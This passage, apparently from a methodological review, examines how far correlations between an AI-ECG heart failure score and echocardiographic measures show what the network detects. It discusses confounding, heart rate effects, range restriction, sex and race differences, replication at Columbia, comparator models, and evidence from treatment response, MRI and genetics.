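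Adjusting for earlier heart failure, one of the six illnesses, is harder to justify because the model was built to predict heart failure. Doctors also diagnose heart failure partly from weak contraction and abnormal ECGs. Because the diagnosis depends on both, adjusting for it can distort the correlation between them in the same way as selective referral.

Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for too much can strengthen or reverse a result, although researchers often assume it can only weaken one. In their simulated data, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education also reduced smoking, and less smoking lowered the risk. Adjusting for smoking removed this protective path and increased the estimate to 13 points.

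Something similar could happen with an AI-ECG score. Doctors prescribe beta blockers to patients with weak hearts, and the drugs slow the heartbeat. If a slower heartbeat lowers the score, the drugs would weaken the correlation between strain and score, and adjusting for them would make it stronger. Smit and colleagues stress that a researcher can judge an adjustment only in relation to a specific effect. The Akershus study describes correlations and does not estimate a causal effect, so no single set of adjustment variables is correct, and it is sensible to report several results side by side.

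The small change from 0.51 to 0.49 may mean that the six illnesses contribute little to the correlation, or that the diagnosis codes record them too poorly for the adjustment to work. Codes from before the ECG show atrial fibrillation in 16% of the cohort, and codes from any time show it in 30%. Some of the difference is new disease, but some patients probably already had the condition without a code. The adjustment also left out body mass index, kidney function and blood pressure. The team could have added body mass index, since it divided heart volumes by body surface area and so must have had height and weight for many patients.

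### Leaving patients out

As a cruder check that does not depend on a regression, the team excluded patients whose automatic ECG analysis showed atrial fibrillation or flutter (a related fast rhythm), conduction block or signs of a thickened left ventricle. This removed 562 of the 2,899 patients with a strain measurement, and the correlation among the rest was 0.54. The network therefore does not depend entirely on these abnormalities. It could still use others, such as Q waves from old heart attacks or flattened T waves, as well as any that the automatic analysis missed.

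The correlation of 0.53 in patients without known heart failure addresses the concern that the score only detects established disease. Here, "known" means that the patient had a diagnosis code before the ECG. About a fifth of the patients without a code received one at or after the examination, so many in this group had heart failure that doctors were just discovering. A detection model would be most useful for these patients, but the result does not show that the correlation is equally strong in people who never develop heart failure.

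### Heart rate

The team did not adjust for heart rate, which the network can detect directly from the spacing of the QRS complexes. Before analysis, they rescaled each lead to a standard average and spread, which removes differences in overall voltage but not in timing.

Heart rate changes the ultrasound measures even when the heart muscle stays the same. In *The impact of heart rate on echocardiographic measures of left ventricular function*, Woelfert, Mjølstad and colleagues (2025) studied 50 patients who had pacemakers and intact electrical conduction from the atria to the ventricles. Pacing the atrium therefore made the heart beat faster while the ventricles contracted in a nearly normal pattern. The researchers raised the rate in steps of 10 beats per minute, and software measured more than 10,000 heartbeats.

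| Measure | At 60 beats per minute | At 140 beats per minute |
|---|---|---|
| GLS (without the minus sign) | 16.0% | 10.9% |
| LVEF | 48% | 32% |
| MAPSE | 11.8 mm | 7.8 mm |
| Volume when full | 121 ml | 84 ml |
| Volume after contraction | 64 ml | 58 ml |

When the heart rate rose from 60 to 140 beats per minute, the volume the ventricle ejected per beat fell from 57 to 26 ml, but total output barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.6 litres per minute. A faster heart has less time to fill, and a less stretched ventricle shortens less. Woelfert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pacing had no effect on strain when doctors gave fluid to keep filling constant.

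Much of this pattern resembles the Akershus results. GLS, LVEF and MAPSE, which all fell by about a third with pacing, have the strongest correlations with the score. Cardiac index (output adjusted for body size) has almost none. If the network gives higher scores to patients with a fast heartbeat, heart rate alone would produce correlations like these. The volume of the full ventricle fits less well, because it also fell by nearly a third with pacing but has a weak positive correlation with the score (0.14).

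A rough calculation suggests that heart rate has a modest effect. In the pacing study, GLS weakened by about 0.64 percentage points for every 10 beats per minute. If heart rate in hospital patients has a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute and GLS one of 4 points, pacing effects would give heart rate a correlation of about 0.29 with GLS. If heart rate also had a correlation of 0.3 with the score, it would contribute about 0.09 to the correlation of 0.57 between the score and GLS, and adjusting for it would leave about 0.53. The true contribution could be smaller, because the two Akershus examinations were 11 hours apart on average and heart rate may have changed in between.

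The pacing results may not carry over exactly. Only eight patients had measurements across the whole range from 60 to 140 beats per minute, and most had nearly normal hearts. Pacing also differs from a naturally fast heartbeat, in which adrenaline makes the muscle contract more strongly. In patients with heart failure, a fast heartbeat is often a response to weak contraction, so heart rate can be a mediator as well as a confounder. Reporting the GLS correlation both with and without adjustment for heart rate would be best, and the Akershus team could calculate both from the ECGs it already has.

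### Patients with similar ejection fractions

The team also divided the patients into three groups by LVEF and recalculated the correlations within each.

| Measure | All patients | LVEF 40% or lower | LVEF 41–49% | LVEF 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLS | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MAPSE | −0.49 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| LVEF | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| Left atrial volume index | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
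| PASP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| E/e′ | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| e′ | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Septal thickness | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The GLS correlation is weaker in every group than in the whole cohort, possibly because of range restriction: patients with similar LVEF also have similar strain, and a correlation shrinks when the patients differ less. The score may therefore follow strain as closely in these patients as in the whole cohort.

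The effect is easiest to see on a scatter plot of score against strain. Cutting out a narrow vertical strip leaves the slope of the line and the scatter around it unchanged. But the line rises less within the strip, so the scatter accounts for more of the variation in scores. If *r* is the correlation in the whole cohort and *u* is the standard deviation of strain in the group divided by that in the whole cohort, then

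*r* in the group = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.57 and a spread 60% of the original, this gives 0.342 ÷ √(0.675 + 0.117) = 0.38, close to the 0.37 observed among patients with preserved LVEF. The 60% is only an illustration, but the correlation can fall this much without the link being weaker.

The formula applies when researchers select patients by strain itself. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, distinguish this from selection on a third variable, using university admissions as an example. A university that wants to know how well an entrance test predicts success can observe only the applicants it admitted, and it may have admitted them on a combination of the test and an interview. At Akershus the third variable is LVEF. Turning round the correction formula that Pfaffel and colleagues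 give, so that it predicts the correlation within a selected group, yields

*r* in the group = (*r*sg − *k* × *r*sl × *r*gl) ÷ √((1 − *k* × *r*sl²)(1 − *k* × *r*gl²))

where *s* is the score, *g* is GLS, *l* is LVEF and *k* is 1 minus the squared ratio of the LVEF spreads. With the earlier assumption of −0.7 for the correlation between GLS and LVEF, a group with half the original spread of LVEF should have a correlation of 0.46. In a group where everyone has the same LVEF, *k* is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary partial correlation, 0.40.

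The observed values of 0.44, 0.34 and 0.37 are close to this range, so range restriction probably explains most of the fall. Both formulas assume that strain and score follow a straight line with even scatter, but the relation flattens in strong hearts, which may explain why the correlation in the preserved group is slightly lower than predicted. Chance may also partly explain the differences between the three groups. With 250 patients, for instance, a correlation of 0.44 would have a margin of error of about 0.10.

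By contrast, the score's correlations with the filling measures change little among patients with an LVEF of 50% or higher. The correlation with E/e′ is 0.36, as in the whole cohort, and the one with PASP falls only from 0.40 to 0.37. The correlation with septal thickness rises. Range restriction would normally weaken these correlations, so their strength is better evidence that filling pressure and wall thickness are related to the score in patients with a preserved LVEF.

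In that group, GLS also no longer has clearly the strongest correlation with the score. Five measures (GLS, PASP, left atrial volume, E/e′ and MAPSE) have correlations between 0.35 and 0.37 in absolute value. The conclusion that the score aligns primarily with contraction therefore applies to the whole cohort, in which many patients have a low LVEF, but not to the patients with a preserved LVEF, among whom HFpEF occurs.

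Wall thickness shows why combining all patients can mislead. When LVEF is preserved, a thick wall is often a sign of long-standing high blood pressure and stiffness. Hearts with a very low LVEF are often dilated, sometimes with thin walls, so a thicker wall does not mean more severe disease. The correlations of 0.26 in the preserved group and −0.05 in the very low group fit this difference, which cannot be seen in the whole-cohort correlation of 0.22.

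### Differences between men and women

Several correlations differ markedly between the sexes, although the network received no information about sex.

| Measure | Men | Women | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLS | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.252 |
| LVEF | −0.49 | −0.39 | < 0.001 |
| PASP | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.027 |
| E/e′ | 0.32 | 0.45 | < 0.001 |
| Septal thickness | 0.11 | 0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Posterior wall thickness | 0.11 | 0.33 | < 0.001 |
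| Left ventricular end-diastolic volume index | 0.22 | −0.01 | < 0.001 |
| Cardiac index | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.001 |
| A | 0.03 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |

The score correlates more strongly with filling pressure and wall thickness in women, and with ejection fraction and chamber size in men. Its correlation with global longitudinal strain (GLS) is almost the same in both sexes.

The *p*-values come from a permutation test. This time a program shuffled the "male" and "female" labels instead of the scores, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted how often the difference between the two correlations was at least as large as the real one. For E/e′ the real difference is 0.13, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a difference at least that large.

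The team ran this test on all 15 measures. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033. Of the eight differences with *p*-values below 0.05, all but PASP also pass this stricter limit. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of them. The seven that pass are not separate findings, though, because the septum and the posterior wall usually thicken together.

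The cause of the sex differences is much less clear. In the May 2026 preprint, Stenhede and colleagues wrote that the model "appears to have learned sex-specific phenotypes". They dropped this claim from the journal version, where they write that the study cannot determine whether the network uses sex-specific ECG features. They call the sex differences hypothesis-generating and list several possible causes.

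One possible explanation is that the disease itself differs between the sexes. Among people with heart failure, HFpEF is more common in women, and men more often have a weak, dilated ventricle. A score that detects heart failure in general would then correlate with filling measures in women and ejection fraction in men, even if it were calculated the same way for both. Consistent with this, several of the stronger correlations in women also appear in the journal version when the analysis includes only patients with an LVEF of 50% or higher.

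Range restriction could also explain the weaker correlation in women. If LVEF varied only three quarters as much among the women as among the men, a correlation of −0.49 would shrink to about −0.39, which would account for the entire observed difference. Comparing the spread of each measure in men and women would be a simple way to check this.

The training label may also contribute. Healthy women have higher NT-proBNP levels than healthy men, but the label used the same limits for both. The 1,000 ng/L required for the heart failure group was 1.4 times the hospital's upper limit of normal for women aged 75 or over, but 2.1 times the limit for men of the same age (486 ng/L). Women could therefore enter the group with levels less far above normal, so the network may have learned from somewhat different kinds of cases in each sex.

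Differences between men and women in why doctors refer them for echocardiography, or in image quality, could also matter. None of these differences shows that the model works less well in one sex. Within each age group, its AUC for a heart failure code within 60 days differed by at most 0.01 between men and women.

### Replication at Columbia

To check whether the correlations hold at another hospital, the team ran the unchanged model on ECGs from 36,286 patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. Each patient had one ECG and one echocardiogram, recorded between 2008 and 2022. The data come from a collection of 100,000 ECGs that Elias and Finer (2026) released in *EchoNext* for research on structural heart disease.

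The two datasets differ in several ways:

| | Akershus | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,147 | 36,286 |
| Longest gap between examinations | 3 days | 1 year |
| Ultrasound measures | 15 | 5 |
| LVEF | From routine reports | Estimated by eye |
| Samples per second in the original ECG | Mostly 500 or 1,000 | 250 |

The five Columbia measures are LVEF, PASP, the speed of the tricuspid leak, septal thickness and posterior wall thickness. They amount to roughly three separate tests, because examiners calculate PASP from the leak's speed and the two walls tend to thicken together.

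The correlations and curve shapes at Columbia were similar to those at Akershus, which is reassuring because the country, equipment and patients were different. However, the differences between the datasets could have offset one another. Columbia had many more patients with a very low LVEF, which tends to strengthen a correlation, while its visual estimates and longer gap between examinations tend to weaken it. The data do not include the exact length of this gap, so the team could not repeat the analysis using only the examinations closest together in time.

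Scores were generally higher at Columbia, even among patients with the same ultrasound value. A rank correlation cannot detect such a shift, but a cut-off chosen at Akershus would flag more patients at Columbia than at Akershus with the same LVEF. The difference could come from sicker patients, different ECG equipment and filtering, or disease that the five measures do not capture. A hospital that adopts the model would therefore need to check the cut-off on its own patients, even if the correlations are similar there.

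Columbia also recorded race and ethnicity. At comparable ultrasound values, Black men generally had the highest median scores, and Asian men had relatively low scores when the ultrasound values were abnormal. The Asian group was small, with 561 men and 521 women, compared with 2,408 Black men and 6,037 White men.

These differences could mean that the model overestimates disease in one group or underestimates it in another. They could also reflect real differences in heart failure that a single ultrasound measure does not show. For example, two patients with an LVEF of 50% may differ in blood pressure, wall thickness and filling pressure. The Columbia data do not include heart failure diagnoses, so the team could not tell which explanation was right. The model's training data add to the concern, since less than 20% of the population around Akershus is of non-European descent. A direct test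 would compare how often patients with the same score have heart failure in each group.

Some of the sex differences appeared again at Columbia. The score followed LVEF more closely in men than in women in every racial group, and it followed wall thickness more closely in women, though by a smaller margin than at Akershus. These differences are therefore unlikely to be a chance result at one Norwegian hospital. The difference in E/e′ remains untested because the Columbia data do not include E/e′.

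The dataset also lists heart rate for every ECG, so researchers could adjust the correlation between LVEF and the score for heart rate. Since pacing reduced LVEF and GLS by about the same proportion, the result would give some indication of how the same adjustment might affect the score's correlation with GLS.

Of the five measures that correlated most strongly with the score at Akershus, the Columbia data include only LVEF and PASP. They lack GLS, MAPSE and left atrial volume, so the strain result could not be tested there. The finding that the score correlates more strongly with GLS than with any other measure therefore still rests on 2,899 patients at one hospital, which also supplied the model's training data.

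## What a correlation leaves open and which tests go further

An AI-ECG score can correlate with strain even if the network uses no waveform feature that weak contraction causes, as long as the feature it does use varies with strain across patients. For example, a hypothetical model that uses only QRS duration could produce such a score.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a wide QRS complex, and 120 of those 200 have weak strain. Of the 800 patients with a narrow complex, 160 have weak strain. If a model gives every wide complex a high score and every narrow one a low score, its scores have a correlation of 0.36 with weak strain, the same as the correlation between the Akershus score and E/e′. But a conduction fault or a scar could have caused both the wide complex and the weak strain, so weak contraction may not have widened the QRS complex in any of these patients.

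The imagined model would miss 160 of the 280 patients with weak strain, because their conduction is normal. If a drug strengthened their contraction without changing conduction, strain would improve and the score would stay the same.

Real models can make this kind of error. *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a South Korean network that detects an LVEF of 40% or lower. At a second hospital, its specificity was 85% overall but only 22% in patients with left bundle branch block, in which the impulse reaches the left ventricle late. It wrongly flagged about 260 of the 333 patients who had this block and an LVEF above 40%. The researchers attribute such errors to confounding, since the block and a low LVEF often occur together. However, the network still separated low from higher LVEF among patients with the block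 (AUC 0.86), so it must use more than the block. The same is probably true of the Akershus model, whose correlation with GLS fell only slightly when the team excluded patients with conduction block and other selected abnormalities.

### Whether other scores have the same profile

One way to test whether a set of correlations is specific to heart failure is to look for the same correlations in a score for another condition. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Pastika, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRE-DM, a network trained on 1.16 million ECGs from a Boston hospital to detect and predict type 2 diabetes. The network detected existing diabetes with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 in three cohorts.

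The training label contained no heart measurements, but higher scores still correlated with thicker ventricular walls, greater left ventricular mass, worse diastolic function and lower LVEF after the researchers removed the part of the score that age and sex predict. In people without diabetes, the score also predicted later heart failure and heart attacks.

These links are plausible because diabetes often occurs with obesity and high blood pressure, which thicken and stiffen the heart. Pastika and colleagues did not adjust for body mass index and say they cannot tell whether the associations are independent of obesity. We would expect a heart failure score to be linked to roughly the same findings of thick walls, poor filling and a lower LVEF, so these links do not show that a model is specific to heart failure, or even that its developers trained it on a heart condition.

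ECGs contain information about many conditions. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* cites work by Lou and colleagues in which AI-ECG reached an AUC above 0.7 for more than 70 clinical outcomes. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* examines whether these models are classifiers for specific conditions or broader markers of cardiovascular risk.

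Models for leaking heart valves have more distinct profiles. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, Liang, Sau and colleagues (2025) used ECGs and echocardiograms from Shanghai to train a separate model for each of three valves. They then correlated each model's score with ultrasound measures in patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the diabetes model's training data.

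| Score trained to predict | Main heart measures it correlated with | Prominent ECG features |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking mitral valve | Left atrial and left ventricular volume, LVEF | Wide QRS with left bundle branch block shape, QRS height, P wave |
| Leaking aortic valve | Left ventricular volume, wall thickness | Wide QRS with left bundle branch block shape, QRS height |
| Leaking tricuspid valve | Size of both atria and both ventricles | Wide QRS with left bundle branch block shape, P wave, T wave |
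| Type 2 diabetes | Wall thickness, left ventricular mass, diastolic dysfunction, LVEF | Wide QRS with left bundle branch block shape, T wave, small R waves in the chest leads |

The heart measures linked to the scores fit the anatomy, since a leaking mitral valve sends blood back into the left atrium and a leaking aortic valve sends it back into the left ventricle. If all three scores reflected only the general severity of heart disease, their profiles across these measures should be much more alike. However, the training labels came from echocardiograms, so they gave the models some information about the chambers.

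The ECG features overlap much more. A wide QRS complex shaped like left bundle branch block is prominent for all four scores, including the one for diabetes. Both teams used the same method on ECGs from the same hospital, so the overlap may partly reflect which wave shapes vary most among that hospital's patients. Still, two scores can correlate with different heart measures while sharing an important waveform feature.

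Even the valve models may not detect disease in the valves themselves. The mitral model was better at predicting secondary leaks, in which an enlarged chamber pulls a healthy valve open, than primary leaks, in which the valve itself is damaged. Its C-index, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, was 0.707 for secondary leaks and 0.659 for primary ones, though the estimate for primary leaks is imprecise. Liang and colleagues think the model detects early changes in the heart chambers, which would explain the difference.

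A fairer comparison runs several models on the same patients, as the Mayo team did when it found that the hospital's low-LVEF model largely missed raised filling pressure. Lee and colleagues also report how the filling-pressure model classified 9,072 test patients with a low LVEF. It classed 33% as having normal pressure, so a weak ventricle does not automatically give a high score. It flagged the other 67%, compared with about 32% of all test patients, but this difference may partly reflect the fact that many people with a weak ventricle do have raised pressure.

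The Akershus team could run a diabetes model and a low-LVEF model on its own 8,147 patients in the same way. If the diabetes score correlated with GLS at, say, 0.45, the heart failure score's correlation of 0.57 would be much less distinctive.

Simple comparators are just as important, and age, heart rate and QRS duration are available for almost every ECG. Suppose these three correlate with strain at 0.30, 0.29 and 0.35 and are unrelated to one another. The best weighted combination of them would have a correlation with strain of

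√(0.30² + 0.29² + 0.35²) = 0.54

which is close to the 0.57 of the Akershus score. These inputs are assumptions, and in real patients the three would overlap, which would usually lower the total. The example shows that a few modest predictors can together produce a correlation that looks impressive for a neural network. Researchers should therefore report the correlation for such a combination next to the one for the score, and test whether the score still correlates with strain after adjustment for all three.

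A stricter comparison would use a model built from many standard ECG measurements. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* compares such models with neural networks. In *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026) used numerical ECG measurements to detect an LVEF below 40% in data from 21,471 patients. If a model like this had the same profile as the Akershus score, the profile would not depend on subtle patterns that only a neural network can find.

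### When the score and the echocardiogram disagree

Patients whose score and echocardiogram disagree can show whether the score contains information that the ultrasound measurement lacks. The published sensitivity and specificity of Mayo's filling-pressure model imply that it disagreed with the echocardiogram in about 17% of test patients:

| | Raised pressure on echocardiogram | Normal pressure on echocardiogram |
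|---|---|---|
| Model: raised | about 18,200 | about 13,100 |
| Model: normal | about 3,700 | about 63,700 |

Mortality was highest in patients with raised pressure by both methods and lowest in those with normal pressure by both. The two groups with conflicting results had similar mortality, between these extremes. A high score or an abnormal echocardiogram was therefore associated with higher mortality even when the other result was normal, and by a similar amount.

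The 13,100 patients with a high score and a normal echocardiogram might have early disease, or they might have raised pressure that the ultrasound criteria missed. Or the model might be wrong about their pressure and be responding to old age, lung disease or kidney disease, all of which also shorten life. Data on deaths from any cause cannot distinguish these explanations, and adjusting for recorded illnesses only partly solves the problem.

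In one Mayo comparison, patients whom the model flagged for grade 3 dysfunction, but whose echocardiogram showed a lower grade, died at the same rate as patients with grade 3 by both methods, and at 1.40 times the rate of patients whose grade 3 dysfunction the model missed. These results are weaker evidence for the model over the echocardiogram than they seem, because the comparison counts flagged patients with grade 2 as false positives, although grade 2 also means raised filling pressure. The model flagged about 13,300 patients without grade 3, and 17,815 test patients had grade 2, so many of the false positives probably had clearly abnormal echocardiograms. The group with missed grade 3 contained only about 400 patients.

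The model also classified as normal 54.7% of the patients who had grade 1 (mild) dysfunction on the echocardiogram. Filling pressure is normal in both categories, so this is not an error about filling pressure. Lee and colleagues point out that grade 1 includes people who are ageing normally as well as people with compensated heart failure. The grade 1 patients whom the model classified as normal had fewer other illnesses and lived longer than those it classified as grade 1, so it may have separated the healthy from the sick.

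However, the patients whom the model called normal were also younger than those it placed in grade 1, with an average age of 66.1 against 71.6. Adult death rates roughly double every eight years, so the age difference alone would make mortality about 1.6 times as high in the older group. The survival curves for this comparison do not adjust for age, so a network that only estimated age would produce a similar pattern. An exercise test would be more informative. In earlier work from the same research group, a third of patients with grade 1 dysfunction at rest developed raised filling pressure during exercise. If this happened much more often in patients whom the model placed in grade 1 than in patients of the same age whom it called normal, the model would be detecting disease as well as age.

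Later changes in the heart are a better outcome than death for testing whether a score detects early disease. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes*, researchers used a network to estimate LVEF and followed patients for later changes in measured LVEF. The network's estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with measured LVEF and an average error of 7.4 percentage points. LVEF readings themselves vary by about as much, so small differences between the estimated and measured values are not very informative.

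Measurement error can also make a model appear to detect disease before LVEF falls. Suppose a patient's true LVEF stays at 48%, but the first reading is 54%. A model that correctly gives this patient a high score will seem to be wrong. The next reading will probably be closer to 48%, and the model will then seem to have predicted a decline that never happened. Repeating the first echocardiogram within a few days would reveal many of these cases.

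Another option is to test the model against an outcome that arises mainly from the part of the heart in question. Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, trained a network to estimate the size and emptying of the left atrium. They then compared its estimates with later strokes in two American cohorts. An atrium that empties poorly can form clots that travel to the brain and cause a cardioembolic stroke, whereas other strokes start in diseased arteries.

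In the older cohort, each standard deviation increase in estimated atrial volume was associated with a 66% higher risk of cardioembolic stroke. The increases for small-vessel and large-artery strokes were 3% and 7%, and both could easily be due to chance. General frailty would probably raise the risk of all three types, so this pattern is good evidence that the estimate reflects the atrium. The results in the second cohort were in the same direction but less precise, with a 38% higher risk of cardioembolic stroke.

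### Following the same patients over time

A score and a heart measurement can correlate across patients because of anything that differs between those patients, including sex, body build and genes. These traits stay nearly constant within one person, so they cannot easily explain why the score and the measurement change together in the same patient.

Liang and colleagues found that in patients who developed a significant valve leak, the scores rose on successive ECGs until the diagnosis and then levelled off or fell slightly. This pattern fits gradual disease better than random error. But patients also age between ECGs, so the rise would be stronger evidence if it were steeper than in people of the same age whose valves stayed healthy.

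Treatment allows a stronger test because it can change the heart within weeks. In obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, thick heart muscle partly blocks the way out of the left ventricle. This creates a pressure difference, called the outflow gradient, which examiners measure by ultrasound. The drug mavacamten treats the condition by making the heart contract less forcefully, which lowers the gradient.

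Siontis, Abreau and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Level Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, applied two independently developed networks for detecting the disease to 216 ECGs from 13 patients in a mavacamten trial. One network came from Mayo and the other from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). With each network, scores fell in 11 of the 13 patients. The researchers related the score to each heart measurement with a mixed model:

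measurement = *a* + *u* + *b* × score + error

Here *u* is a separate adjustment for each patient, which allows some patients to have higher values throughout. The slope *b* is how much the measurement varies with the score, both in standard deviations. For the gradient after exercise, *b* was 0.70 with the UCSF network and 0.40 with the Mayo network. For maximum wall thickness, it was only about 0.15 with either network.

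This is stronger evidence than a correlation between patients, but it has two weaknesses. All 13 patients took the drug, so any two quantities that changed steadily during treatment would be correlated, even if neither affected the other. The patient adjustment also does not completely remove differences between patients, so *b* mixes those differences with changes over time. Subtracting each patient's average from that patient's values first would isolate the changes over time. Researchers could then test whether the score fell most in the patients whose gradient fell most.

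The gradient during straining and the NT-proBNP level stopped falling after about 100 days, but the scores kept falling until about 200 days. If the networks used a waveform feature that depended directly on the obstruction, the scores should have fallen as fast as the gradient. The scores more likely reflect slower changes in the heart muscle, which the lower gradient or the drug itself may have caused.

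Surgery helps separate these two possibilities. Removing part of the thick muscle also relieves the obstruction, but it leaves the disease in the rest of the heart. A score for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy has generally not fallen after this operation, although it fell in patients on mavacamten. This suggests the score does not simply follow the gradient. However, surgery leaves a scar and can damage the conduction system, and either could keep the score high.

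Running several models on the same ECGs shows whether treatment changes one score or all of them. *Assessment of Positive Cardiac Remodeling in Hypertrophic Obstructive Cardiomyopathy* (Suppah, Roehl and colleagues, 2024) applied three Mayo models to ECGs from 16 patients. The table gives the median values.

| | Before mavacamten | After 12 weeks | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy score | 72% | 7% | 0.001 |
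| Atrial fibrillation score | 14% | 10% | 0.020 |
| Low-LVEF score | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.77 |
| Outflow gradient | 72.5 mmHg | 36.5 mmHg | 0.005 |

The hypertrophic cardiomyopathy score fell sharply while the low-LVEF score hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that the drug did not lower scores across the board, because the low-LVEF score started so close to zero that it had no room to fall. The median also doesn't show how widely patients varied. After treatment, the middle half of the hypertrophic cardiomyopathy scores spanned 86 percentage points, so about a quarter of the patients must still have had a score of 86% or more.

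Tests of treatment response also need simple comparators. *ECG markers of left ventricular hypertrophy indicate response to mavacamten*, a German study of 31 patients, found that conventional ECG measures also reflect the response to treatment. A neural network's score would have to track changes in the heart more closely than these measures do to show that it adds anything.

At Mayo, the scores from two models separated clearly in a 30-year-old woman who developed heart failure after childbirth. Her LVEF was 30%, and the hospital's models initially indicated both a low LVEF and raised filling pressure. Treatment relieved her symptoms, but her LVEF stayed low. At follow-up, the low-LVEF model still gave an abnormal result, while the filling-pressure model gave a normal one. One selected case proves little, but a series of such patients could show that the two models detect different properties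 of the heart.

The South Korean team instead used repeated examinations to correct each patient's score. Its network received information from up to three earlier visits, including the measured LVEF, the score and the time since each ECG. In follow-up examinations at the second hospital, this information raised the AUC from 0.910 to 0.940. Among patients with atrial fibrillation or flutter, specificity rose from 52% to 90%, though sensitivity fell from 94% to 79%.

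This suggests that part of the original score is a stable feature of the patient that has little to do with current LVEF. But an earlier LVEF of 35% makes a low LVEF likely today whatever the ECG looks like, so part of the gain probably comes from the old measurement alone. The single-lead ECG results support this, because the single-lead model had a clearly lower AUC than the twelve-lead model without patient history (0.872 against 0.910) but almost the same AUC with it (0.937 against 0.940). With ECG history but no earlier LVEF, the twelve-lead model reached 0.920, a much smaller gain.

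None of these figures shows whether a patient's score changes when LVEF changes. Researchers could test this by correlating the two changes, but they should expect a modest result even if the link is strong. A change contains the errors of two measurements, while much of the real difference between patients cancels out. If a quantity varies equally at both visits, then

reliability of change = (reliability − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

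where *r* is the correlation between the values at the two visits. Suppose LVEF has a reliability of 0.90 and an *r* of 0.80. The reliability of its change is then only 0.50. For a score with a reliability of 0.95 and an *r* of 0.85, it is 0.67. Even if the true changes matched perfectly, the observed correlation would be √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58. Studies of treatments with large effects on the heart are therefore more informative than routine follow-up, where most hearts change little.

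### Catheters, MRI and genes

A score could correlate with errors in the ultrasound measures of filling pressure rather than with the pressure itself. For example, e′ falls with age even in healthy people, which raises E/e′. If age had a correlation of 0.6 with both the score and E/e′, it would produce a correlation of 0.36 between them, the same as the Akershus figure. True filling pressure with the same correlations would also produce 0.36.

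Measuring pressure with a catheter in the heart can help distinguish between these explanations. If the score follows true pressure, it should rise with catheter pressure among patients with the same E/e′, but not with E/e′ among patients with the same catheter pressure. Neither the Mayo study nor the Akershus study included catheter measurements. A study that did would have to use patients whose doctors had a reason to order a catheter examination, so its results might not apply to healthier people.

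Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a more practical reference for the heart's size and pumping. It does not depend on how well ultrasound passes through the chest, so it is especially useful in patients with obesity or lung disease. Brody and colleagues trained their left atrial network on MRI scans and same-day ECGs from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. In volunteers not used for training, the network's estimates correlated at 0.50 with measured atrial volume and at 0.40 with the share of blood that the atrium empties. In an American cohort, the correlations were 0.30 to 0.34.

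Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARDIAC-FM*, report higher correlations from the same British study, ranging from 0.51 for LVEF to 0.79 for left ventricular mass. But men have heavier hearts than women, and a network can recognise sex from an ECG. If the average mass in men were *d* standard deviations above that in women, with equal numbers and equal spread within each sex, sex alone would have a correlation with mass of

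*d* ÷ √(*d*² + 4)

For a *d* of 1.5, this is 0.60. Correlations within each sex, or with mass divided by body surface area, would show how much the network detects beyond body size.

Because both networks were trained on MRI, these correlations measure accuracy and do not independently explain a score. Correlations with NT-proBNP, a blood marker of stress on the heart, are more informative. In the American cohort, they were 0.33 to 0.37 for the network's estimates of the atrial measures but only 0.16 to 0.28 for the atrial measures from MRI, ignoring the sign. Evidently, even a network trained on one specific measurement can produce a score that contains information about other properties of the heart.

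Disease and treatment cannot change the DNA variants a person inherits, which makes genetic data a stable reference. Brody and colleagues estimated how strongly common variants affect the network's output in 33,245 people, and compared these effects with the variants' effects on the same measures from MRI. A genetic correlation of 1 would mean that the variants influence both in the same proportions, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their effects are unrelated. The correlation was 0.34 for maximum atrial volume, 0.47 for minimum volume and 0.62 for emptying. Squaring these correlations gives the share of genetic variation that the network's output has in common with each measure, which ranges from 12% to 38%.

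These genetic correlations make it unlikely that the ECG estimates are linked to the atrium only because sick people have both abnormal ECGs and large atria. But genes explain only 14 to 17% of the variation in the network's output. If they explained 30% of the variation in minimum atrial volume on MRI, shared genetic effects would account for only 0.10 of the observed correlation of 0.50 (0.47 × √(0.15 × 0.30) = 0.10). A genetic correlation also does not identify the pathway, because a variant that affects blood pressure could change both the atrium and the ECG.

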